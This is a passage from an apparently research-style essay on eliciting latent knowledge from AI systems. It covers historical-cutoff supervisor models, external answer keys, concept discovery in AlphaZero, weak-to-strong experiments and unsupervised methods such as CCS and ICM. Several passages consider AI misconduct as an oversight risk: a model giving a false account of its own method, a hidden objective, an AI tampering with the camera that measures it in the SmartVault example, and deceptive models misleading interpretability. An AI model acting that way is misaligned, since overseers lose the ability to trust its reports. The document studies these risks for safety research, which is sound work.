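The nearest precedent is a set of tests in *ProgressGym* by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama 3 models further on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used these models in place of people from those times. An AI system then learned from the preferences of each century's model in turn. In one test, the AI system's score depended on how close its values came to those of later centuries, so the supervisor came from an earlier time than the scoring standard.

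But the tests concern moral values, and a later century's values are not facts that an earlier century had missed. The Llama models were also trained on modern text before they were trained on historical text. Qiu and colleagues report that these models had only a limited ability to reflect the values of their periods.

Anyone running the missing experiment would have to work with historical models, which are weak in general. Luo and colleagues tested several models on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

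| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters | Easier questions correct | Harder questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

If a student of TypewriterLM did badly, the cause might be a missing concept or simply poor labels. Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of Talkie that could help to separate the two causes. The twin has the same design and used the same amount of training computation, but it learned from recent web pages. Experimenters could have Talkie and its twin each supervise a copy of the same student, then compare the two students on questions that people could have answered in 1930 and on questions that depend on later concepts.

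Suppose the twin's student scores 80 per cent on the older questions and talkie's student scores 76. On the questions that need later concepts, they score 78 and 50. The 4-point difference on the older questions reflects talkie's general weakness, including errors in its scanned text. The difference on the later questions is 28 points, so the missing concepts would account for roughly 24 of them. Any modern knowledge that had leaked into talkie would make this estimate too low.

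The experimenters could also vary the supervisor's cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists a family of models called Ranke-4B with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. If students did worse the earlier the supervisor's cutoff was, and only on questions that depended on the missing years, this would be better evidence about missing concepts than any single comparison.

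### What a withheld concept can stand in for

A historical supervisor reproduces more of the original problem than it may seem to. It can read the question about the sun but lacks the concept needed to answer it, so for the supervisor this question belongs in the second row of the opening table. A question about how transistors work would be like those in the third row, since the supervisor could not have asked it. The difference from the original problem is that "people" now means the people of 1913. Both questions belong in the first row for people today.

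The sceptic can reply that historical supervisors do nothing about pretraining leakage, because the student learned about fusion from modern textbooks. Historical supervisors do better on imitation saliency, because a modern model was trained on many old books and should easily predict what their writers would say. De Bernardis found some sign of this in the modern model before fine-tuning. When a prompt imitated old scholarship, the model sometimes described a universe that revolved around the Earth.

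To remove the leakage as well, the student would have to work out the withheld concept for itself, as the string-theory test requires. Historical models are a long way from doing this. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some problems, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

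De Bernardis also trained a small model from scratch, first on general literature with the astronomy removed and then on the pre-Copernican works. About 6 per cent of its completions mentioned a moving Earth, but none gave a coherent theory. The rate was slightly higher before the model was trained on the pre-Copernican works. These mentions may come from modern knowledge in the general literature, which included fairly recent books, and De Bernardis cannot guarantee that the filters caught every indirect reference.

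A model that rediscovered the sun-centred system would have shown only that it could reason in a new way with familiar concepts. De Bernardis points out that Copernican astronomy rearranged concepts people already had, such as planets and orbits, whereas the change from humours to bacteria in medicine introduced new entities. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, imagine a more demanding test. A model that has never been exposed to mathematics sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and has to arrive at the concept of number and use it again later. They claim that no current system could do this.

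However well experimenters run these tests, they can also only withhold concepts they have, which somebody once formed and managed to explain to others. Christiano and colleagues worry about concepts for which explanation is very inefficient compared with training a model, and few of those will have spread this way. Messy mismatch is even harder to imitate. Experimenters can find and remove the books that mention fusion, but they can't do the same for correlations that nobody has managed to separate into parts.

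How much this matters depends on what it means to lack a concept. By ARC's standard, people can lack a concept even if they would acquire it with more time or help, as physicists in 1913 lacked fusion. If most of the concepts that future systems use are like fusion, historical supervisors are a good model of our position. We might learn little from good results with historical supervisors if most of those concepts are ones people could not learn in any reasonable time.

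### Answers that people did not supply

People can make many mistakes in an answer key even when they have all the concepts they need. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a correction in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Where the recorded answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly would have lost marks.

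Mathematicians can recognise such errors once somebody finds them, so they are much less troubling than errors that depend on a concept people lack. Experimenters could also use them to test whether a student reproduces real human mistakes, by training it on an uncorrected key and scoring it with the corrected one. This test would be in the table's first row, because someone was able to make the corrections.

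To reach the second row, experimenters need answers that do not depend on human judgement at all. *Vintage Large Language Models* mentions algorithms as one source of correct answers, as when the rules of a game determine who has won. Experimenters can also get such answers by running a program, checking a formal proof or taking a laboratory measurement.

In the turbine example, the engineers could use their theory's labels only for training, and score the students against the record of which blades later cracked. On the 60 designs that the theory gets wrong, the copier would score zero and the honest student 100 per cent, a much clearer contrast than in their overall scores. The experimenters would also need to train another copy of the model on part of the record. If that copy did no better than the engineers on the remaining difficult designs, there would be no sign that the model knew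 more than they did. This seems the most direct way to test the second row with present methods, although a good score would still not show which concepts the student had used.

#### Different checks settle different things

A game's result is definite and easy to obtain, but it comes only at the end and doesn't identify the move that decided the game. Programs such as AlphaZero learned from results alone, so their knowledge need not have come from people. An experimenter who wants to know whether one move was better than another usually has to rely on an engine's evaluation instead of a person's judgement. Running a program shows what it does on the inputs somebody chose to test, but it can pass those tests and fail on others.

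Proof checkers are stricter. In the programming language Lean, a computer can verify that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, some of them with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, readers can be confident that the formal statement is true even if they don't follow the argument. They still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the manuscript's claim in ordinary mathematical language. People have to check every step of the manuscripts without formal proofs.

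A machine-checked proof is also an odd example of knowledge that people lack. Each step uses definitions that people can read, so a patient mathematician could in principle verify the proof by hand. But the mathematician might not know the idea that motivated the steps, and the proof need not contain that idea for a checker such as Lean to accept the proof. If the model used an unfamiliar method but, when asked, described a standard one, Lean would still accept the proof.

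This limits every external check as a test of ELK. Such a check can confirm that a reporter gave the right answer about the blade, the game or the theorem, but not that the reporter described how the system reached that answer. The limitation matters most for questions about the system itself, such as whether it has a hidden objective, because there is no laboratory measurement to compare with the answer.

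Measurements provide a reliable external answer key only if the system under test can't interfere with the instrument, including in ways that the experimenters have no concept of. Experimenters can arrange this for a model that predicts metal fatigue, because its predictions don't affect whether the blades crack or what is recorded. They would find it much harder with a capable system that acts in the world. In the SmartVault, for example, the camera is a measuring instrument, but the AI's actions can affect what the camera records.

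#### Questions that nobody can state

Cao and Yang see a deeper problem with external checks, which they call the verifier gap. A proof checker or a set of program tests works because somebody has already defined the language for writing solutions and the standard for success. A new concept may not have such a standard yet. This differs from a check that is only slow, such as years of clinical trials for a drug, where the standard already exists.

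They describe when a concept is worth having in terms of the length of solutions. For each task *f*, let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution that someone can find with a limited amount of searching. Adding a concept π changes this to *L′*(*f*), and defining the concept takes length *L*(π). The concept pays for itself if

*L*(π) + Σ *L′*(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*)

where the sums run over a family of tasks. Suppose a definition takes 40 symbols and shortens each solution from 20 symbols to 12. Over ten tasks, the total falls from 200 to 160. Over four tasks, it rises from 80 to 88, so the concept isn't worth defining. Cao and Yang also require that the concept bring some tasks within reach that nobody could solve before with the same amount of searching.

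An external answer key can help measure both effects, but only for tasks that people can already state. Cao and Yang argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene proved useful largely through questions that nobody could have asked beforehand. Those questions would have been missing from the sum and from any answer key written at the time.

External checks therefore don't cover the table's third row. A record of what a city's residents later say and do might show that the imagined theory of memes and sociology predicts far better than any sociologist, but the record wouldn't show which of the theory's states the city had been in.

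## Whether machines hold concepts people lack, and whether people can learn them

How well historical models stand in for today's supervisors depends on how many of the concepts people lack are ones they could learn. Part of this question can be studied with existing machines. Researchers have searched a chess program for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They have also tested whether a strategy discovered by a machine persists among people after the machine is gone.

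### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts

Chess is convenient for studying this question because programs play far better than people do, and centuries of recorded study give a fair idea of what people know. Schut and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore continuations and choose a move.

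Schut and colleagues first looked for layers of AlphaZero's network that might hold something new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each layer's activity spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In the layer that proposes moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games (728 directions against 730), so the extra variety arose inside the network. They treat the count as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The surplus of 3 to 5 per cent is a reason to look in those layers, but it doesn't show that the extra directions are concepts.

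They represent a concept as a vector *v*, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in a layer. Multiplying *v* by the layer's activity, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find a vector, they take a position in which AlphaZero's search chose one line of play over a clearly worse one. Write *z*⁺<sub>t</sub> for the layer's activity at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻<sub>t</sub> for its activity at the same step of the worse line. The problem is then to

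minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*⁻<sub>t</sub> for every step *t*

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries, ignoring their signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which suits the definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. The problem is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

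Suppose a layer has three units. Their activity is (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (0, 1, 1) in the worse one, and the chosen line must score at least 1 point higher. The vectors (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both achieve this. The method picks the first because the absolute values of its entries sum to 0.5, while those of the second sum to 1. Neither vector uses the second unit, which is equally active in both lines.

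The real problem has thousands of units, and the chosen line has to score higher than several worse lines that branch off at different moves. For plans meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the chosen line has to score lower than the worse ones. Schut and colleagues leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

The search uses no labeled positions, so it can find things that people have no label for. For this reason, the LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the study to ELK. It cites an argument by Collin Burns that unsupervised searches for concepts should still work on superhuman systems. Such searches would be an empirical approach to ELK that aims to succeed in typical cases, whereas ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

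### Filtering out most of what the search found

Many of the vectors represented ideas that chess players already have, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late. They then applied two filters.

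The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took the latest version whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained it to match the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

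The novelty filter asks whether the directions that appear in human games are enough to rebuild the vector. Let *u*ʰ₁, *u*ʰ₂, … be the main directions of the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and *u*ᵃ₁, *u*ᵃ₂, … the main directions on AlphaZero's games. The novelty score compares the error that remains after the best reconstruction from *k* directions of each kind:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ β<sub>i</sub>*u*ʰ<sub>i</sub>‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γ<sub>i</sub>*u*ᵃ<sub>i</sub>‖²

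The minimum is over the weights β in the first term and γ in the second. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left by the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

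"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter runs human games through AlphaZero's network, so both sets of directions describe AlphaZero's activity. The filter could count an idea as new if players understand it but rarely get to use it in a game. It could also miss a new idea if AlphaZero represents it with directions that represent something else in human games.

### What four grandmasters learned

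Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. The test had three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

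Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

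All four improved, though the fourth gained only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

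Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same test. They did have a comparison for the student network, which was the same network trained on random positions. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or something more general, such as to distrust the natural move when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the middle phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive ideas, but they reply that players at this level look for such ideas anyway. Their results with the student network give some reason for doubt, because training it on one concept also improved its agreement with AlphaZero on random positions. Chance differences in difficulty could also matter, because each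 phase had only four puzzles for each concept.

### Are the concepts new?

One of the published puzzles shows the kind of thing the grandmasters were asked to learn. The grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. This takes two moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakens the area around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as 6. According to AlphaZero's calculations, White is then better, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

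Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen. They were surprised to see the two combined in a position where general principles favor something else. The grandmaster who studied this concept called one of its ideas useful but "not natural", and solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. They conjecture that people learn habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero connects ideas to positions differently.

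On that reading, AlphaZero's advantage is partly knowledge of when to use familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues still count this knowledge as part of M−H, but it is very different from a model of a vault in terms no person could recognise.

### The filter removes the hardest cases

The study selected concepts that could be taught, so it can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. Concepts that no person or machine can learn from a modest number of examples matter most for ELK, and the first filter removes them. Much of the rejected 97.6 per cent was familiar, useless or specific to a single position, so it shouldn't all be counted as knowledge beyond human reach. The study doesn't report how many rejected concepts fall into each group.

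Passing the filter is also weak evidence that people can learn a concept, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had the same architecture and had already learned much of what the finished version learned. The human learners were also unusually well placed. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the new ideas might fall within their "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles, and the supervisors of a future system may be more like club players than champions.

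The search finds only concepts that a single direction in a layer can represent. There is plenty of evidence that networks represent many concepts this way, but the search would find little in a case of messy mismatch, where a model's knowledge doesn't divide into units. Success with the concepts it did find is therefore hardly any evidence about messy mismatch, the kind that most worries Christiano and colleagues.

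Still, the study is closer than the proxy setups are to the case where an AI uses concepts people lack. Its answer key came from a machine, the best human players got most of the answers wrong at first, and the researchers didn't know in advance what the concepts would be. It shows that people can probably learn some of what a superhuman system knows from examples, without anyone putting it into words.

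### New words for machine concepts

Examples were enough for grandmasters, but chess players also use words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss each other's games. They developed these words by playing and arguing together over many years. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need to develop a similar vocabulary for the concepts of AI systems. One reason is that a description needs a useful level of detail. The complete list of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody understands the network by reading it. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to predict a move. Words that survive in a language tend to have a level of detail between these extremes.

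Words can also be combined. Anyone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard to follow if speakers had to describe a house each time. And a new word helps researchers avoid assuming too much about a unit. If they call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it works like human sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with a language model. They added new words and trained only their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words in the model, using data about which of two responses was preferable. One word stood for a limit on response length and another for variety among responses. In ordinary prompts, the first word led the model to produce responses of the intended length, and the second led to more varied responses.

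Both of those words convey a human concept to the model. More relevant here is the word for the model's own notion of a good response, which conveys a concept from the model to people. A prompt containing that word produces responses that fit the model's notion, and people can study them, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. But a reader who finds a pattern may have found a human concept that merely overlaps with the model's. To test this, experimenters could ask readers to predict which new responses would fit the model's notion, and compare their accuracy with that of readers who had never seen the word in use.

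Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that the model should do the teaching. A language model would track what a person knows and finds confusing, and adjust its explanations over a long conversation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, introduces a concept called super_chess_37, and designs puzzles that lead the player to it step by step.

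This is a proposal without results, and testing it would be difficult. The learner's replies shape each lesson, so lessons vary and are hard to compare in a controlled way. If the knowledge is superhuman, the learner and everyone else may be unable to confirm that the lesson was right.

Learning concepts from a model also requires the model to be honest. Kim and colleagues say that their approach relies on a cooperative model, may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work than direct inspection of a model's internals. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal activity, and looking for contradictions between its explanations and what researchers observe. For ELK, though, relying on the model as a teacher is close to circular. People want the missing concepts to check a reporter's answers, but they would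 be getting those concepts from a system whose honesty they can't yet check.

### Whether people keep what a machine discovers

A concept learned from a machine does little for supervision if only one person ever learns it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people pass on what they learn from a machine. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on small networks of nodes joined by links. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points. Players had ten moves and could see only the links leading out of nodes they had visited.

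The obvious strategy was to take the best link available and avoid losses. It could earn up to 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 at the start to reach a region with links worth 400. It could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. A simple learning program found this strategy after a few minutes of training.

The researchers created 30 populations with five generations of eight players each. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program, and all the other players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves on four networks. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

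Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. In nine of these 15 populations, at least one person used the strategy in every later generation, and the other six populations lost it. In the final generation, people in the populations that began with machines still scored about 229 points more than people in the all-human ones. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each later generation described the strategy when asked to write how they played, so they had done more than copy moves.

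People easily retained the discovery, though it had been hard for them to make, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will come to share the machine's concepts. However, everybody already has the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. People learned from the machine where to apply it, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero.

The researchers also had to tune the game to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. Similarly, in a computer simulation, adding machines made a lasting difference only when a strategy was hard for people to discover but not too hard to pass on. The experiment therefore shows that there is a middle range of discoveries that people can keep, but it doesn't show how much of what advanced systems have learned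 falls within that range.

Success also depended on learners being able to see a score. People chose to learn from machines because the machines' results were better, and in the simulation the benefit disappeared when learners picked their teachers at random. Go provides similar feedback, since a player who tries one of AlphaGo's ideas soon finds out whether it wins. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that people have played considerably better since AlphaGo. Someone supervising a system whose work nobody can evaluate has no such score, and could as easily adopt a concept that makes the system look good as one that reveals its faults.

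### Concepts from scientific models

Science would provide more convincing examples than games, because scientific concepts have to describe a world that nobody designed. Brinkmann and colleagues use AlphaFold as their example of a discovery that people can't learn. Unlike AlphaGo, which gave players new intuitions about Go, AlphaFold has so far not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

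King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reviews six decades of attempts to automate discovery. The robot scientist Adam, which King helped to build, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and revised the hypotheses. It discovered new facts, but it stated its hypotheses in a logical language its designers had supplied. Programs such as AM and EURISKO, from the 1970s and 1980s, also tried to generate concepts. King says it is still unresolved how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

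That is a judgement about machines that use new concepts in scientific reasoning. It doesn't settle what a predictive network such as AlphaFold has learned internally. AlphaFold may have learned principles of folding that biologists could use if somebody extracted them, or its skill may depend on many small correlations that nobody could summarize. Its predictions would be equally accurate in either case. The lack of concepts passed from machines to people could therefore mean that the machines have few concepts of their own, or that people can't extract them. These two possibilities have opposite implications for supervision.

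### Do models only inherit their concepts?

Cao and Yang argue that current models do form concepts but inherit them from their training data, and rarely determine on their own that they need new ones. They cite recent analyses that found language models' research ideas mostly recombine existing ones. If models' concepts come from human writing, people presumably have most of them already, and the proxy setups may be a fair model of today's systems.

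The exceptions they mention are modest. One is DreamCoder, a program that solves a set of programming tasks, looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, and saves the useful ones as new functions to use on later tasks. This is a kind of concept formation, but it takes place within a formal language, and people chose the tasks and supplied the scoring rule.

However, a concept inherited from training data need not have come from people. AlphaZero's training data were its own games. A network that learns from protein structures or telescope images can pick up regularities that no biologist or astronomer has noticed, and even human writing may contain statistical patterns that its writers are unaware of. Cao and Yang mainly ask whether a system can create a concept on its own initiative and keep it for later use. A system that cannot do this could still have learned many concepts from its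 data that people lack.

Their argument is therefore strongest for models that learn mostly from human text, and weaker for systems that learn from experiments, simulations or their own trial and error. Most proxy experiments use the first kind, although the worry about concepts people lack is mostly about the second.

### Natural abstractions

Machines might also end up with human concepts because of how the world is structured. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, holds that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. The reason is that most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference further away. Somebody who wants to know whether a balloon will burst needs the temperature and pressure of the gas but not the position of every molecule.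 Any efficient learner should find such summaries useful, whatever it is made of.

AlphaZero provides some support for the idea that machines converge with people on concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the system learned human concepts, and it had no human games to copy them from. But it played the same game as people, who had already spent centuries working out what matters in it. It is less clear that a system would converge with people on subjects that people have studied only briefly or not at all. Even in chess the evidence is mixed, since Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to detect in the deeper layers of their grandmaster-level network.

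Hewitt and colleagues dispute a similar view, that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They argue that the gap may have seemed to close while machines were approaching human performance, but there is no reason for the gap to stay closed once machines surpass it. They also note that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons people can't yet work out.

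Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. The usual illustration of Yudkowsky's more pessimistic position is an AI that models everything as quantum fields. It can simulate people, so they exist somewhere in its model, but it never has to use a concept such as "person" or "approval" to make a prediction. If it can calculate which sounds from its loudspeaker will lead to which results, it can hold a fluent conversation without thinking in human terms.

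An optimist can object that such a system would get a lot of practice at translation. If it learned by predicting books, it would constantly have to turn its simulation of an author into the words on the page. A system that can do this should also be able to work out what people mean by "company" or "approve".

The pessimist answers that training rewards only correct predictions, and many internal quantities could produce them. Suppose the system learns to predict a philosopher's judgements. It might be tracking her opinions, or the sound waves in a certain part of her office. Both give the same predictions as long as she is in the room, but only tracking her opinions helps when the system has to act on what she would have said in her absence. Testing the system on judgements it hasn't seen would not reveal the problem if she was in her office for all of those too. Under the natural abstraction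 hypothesis, the system is less likely to track the sound waves, because her opinions should be a much more useful summary.

This dispute is about whether machines will have people's concepts. Natural abstractions would make the overlap between the two circles large, which is good for translation and narrow elicitation, but they wouldn't make M−H small. A machine that shares all our concepts could have many others, just as a doctor shares a patient's concept of a fever and also has concepts the patient has never heard of. The hypothesis might even predict these extra concepts, because a system with better instruments or more computing power could find useful summaries of things people have never been able to observe. Whether people could learn those summaries depends on how much there is to learn and how quickly they can learn it, and the hypothesis doesn't limit either.

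## Whether training on human labels brings out knowledge the labels do not describe

People may be able to use a machine's concepts without learning them. Someone can order a dish by pointing at it without knowing its name or how to cook it, and a human label might likewise point a model to knowledge the labeller lacks. But when labels fit several of a model's concepts, training tends to pick out the most salient one, so the intended concept has to be more salient than rivals such as the model's idea of what people would say.

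### What weak labels bring out

Burns and colleagues looked for signs that their strong students already represented the right answers. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to learn the mistakes and the training rewarded them for doing so.

Students copied more of their supervisors' errors as training went on. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have added 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but finding that peak requires the true answers.

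The researchers also used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. If a probe does well, the model represents the concept in an easily accessible form. They compared three ways of getting answers from the strong model, averaged over some of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the pretrained model, using true labels | 72% |
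| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then train a probe using true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the weak labels, which included mistakes, made the true answers easier for a probe to read from the model and closed 60 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. This is good evidence that training on labels can bring out knowledge the labels do not contain. The method is incomplete, because the probe still needed true labels to find that knowledge.

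These results also depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. In an extreme version of imitation saliency, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the confidence loss.

Another test varied the kind of error in the labels while holding their accuracy constant. In one case, the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped some of the true labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate, and the student ended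 up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own mistakes, as the turbine engineers' copier would.

Even correct labels may not improve a model's performance on problems much harder than the labeled ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models generally improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

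### A student that had never seen a label

Pretraining leakage was not a problem in the image experiment because the students were two DINO models, which are vision models trained on pictures alone, with no captions or category names. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into categories. The researchers trained linear probes on the DINO models using AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on 10,000 other pictures.

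| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling with true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model acquired without anyone describing it. The better student left more of its ability unused, finishing almost 11 points below its ceiling, compared with 3 points for the other.

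This setup removes the leaked answers, but the test still uses human categories. AlexNet learned the categories from human labels, and human labels determined which answers were right. The pictures are also mostly photographs, and people tend to photograph things they have names for. A DINO model may well sort pictures in ways nobody would recognise, but the experiment measured only how well its representations matched categories that people already use.

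### Eliciting knowledge without labels

If human labels limit what training can bring out, researchers could try training without them. Several methods look for answers that are consistent with each other, on the assumption that a model's true beliefs are consistent. The argument from the answer key does not seem to apply to these methods, at least during training.

One of them, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), dates from 2022. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe reads the model's activity on each version and outputs a probability that the version is true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The probe has to minimize

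(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

averaged over many questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is small when the probe is confident that one of the answers is false. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that outputs 0.5 for both is consistent but undecided, and has a loss of 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average activity for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.

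This formula has no term for truth, so a probe that tracks what most people would believe can have as low a loss as one that tracks truth. Requiring consistency reduces the number of candidate concepts, but the method has to rely on salience to distinguish truth from those that remain.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to narrow the choice with a stronger requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. The score for a complete set of labels is

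α Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled examples) − *I*

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to label *y*<sub>i</sub> for example *x*<sub>i</sub>, *I* counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the logarithms add up to about −0.4. If it can only guess at each, they add up to about −2.8. A high score suggests that the labels express a single idea that the model has. Counting contradictions helps to rule out trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true".

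There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
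5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

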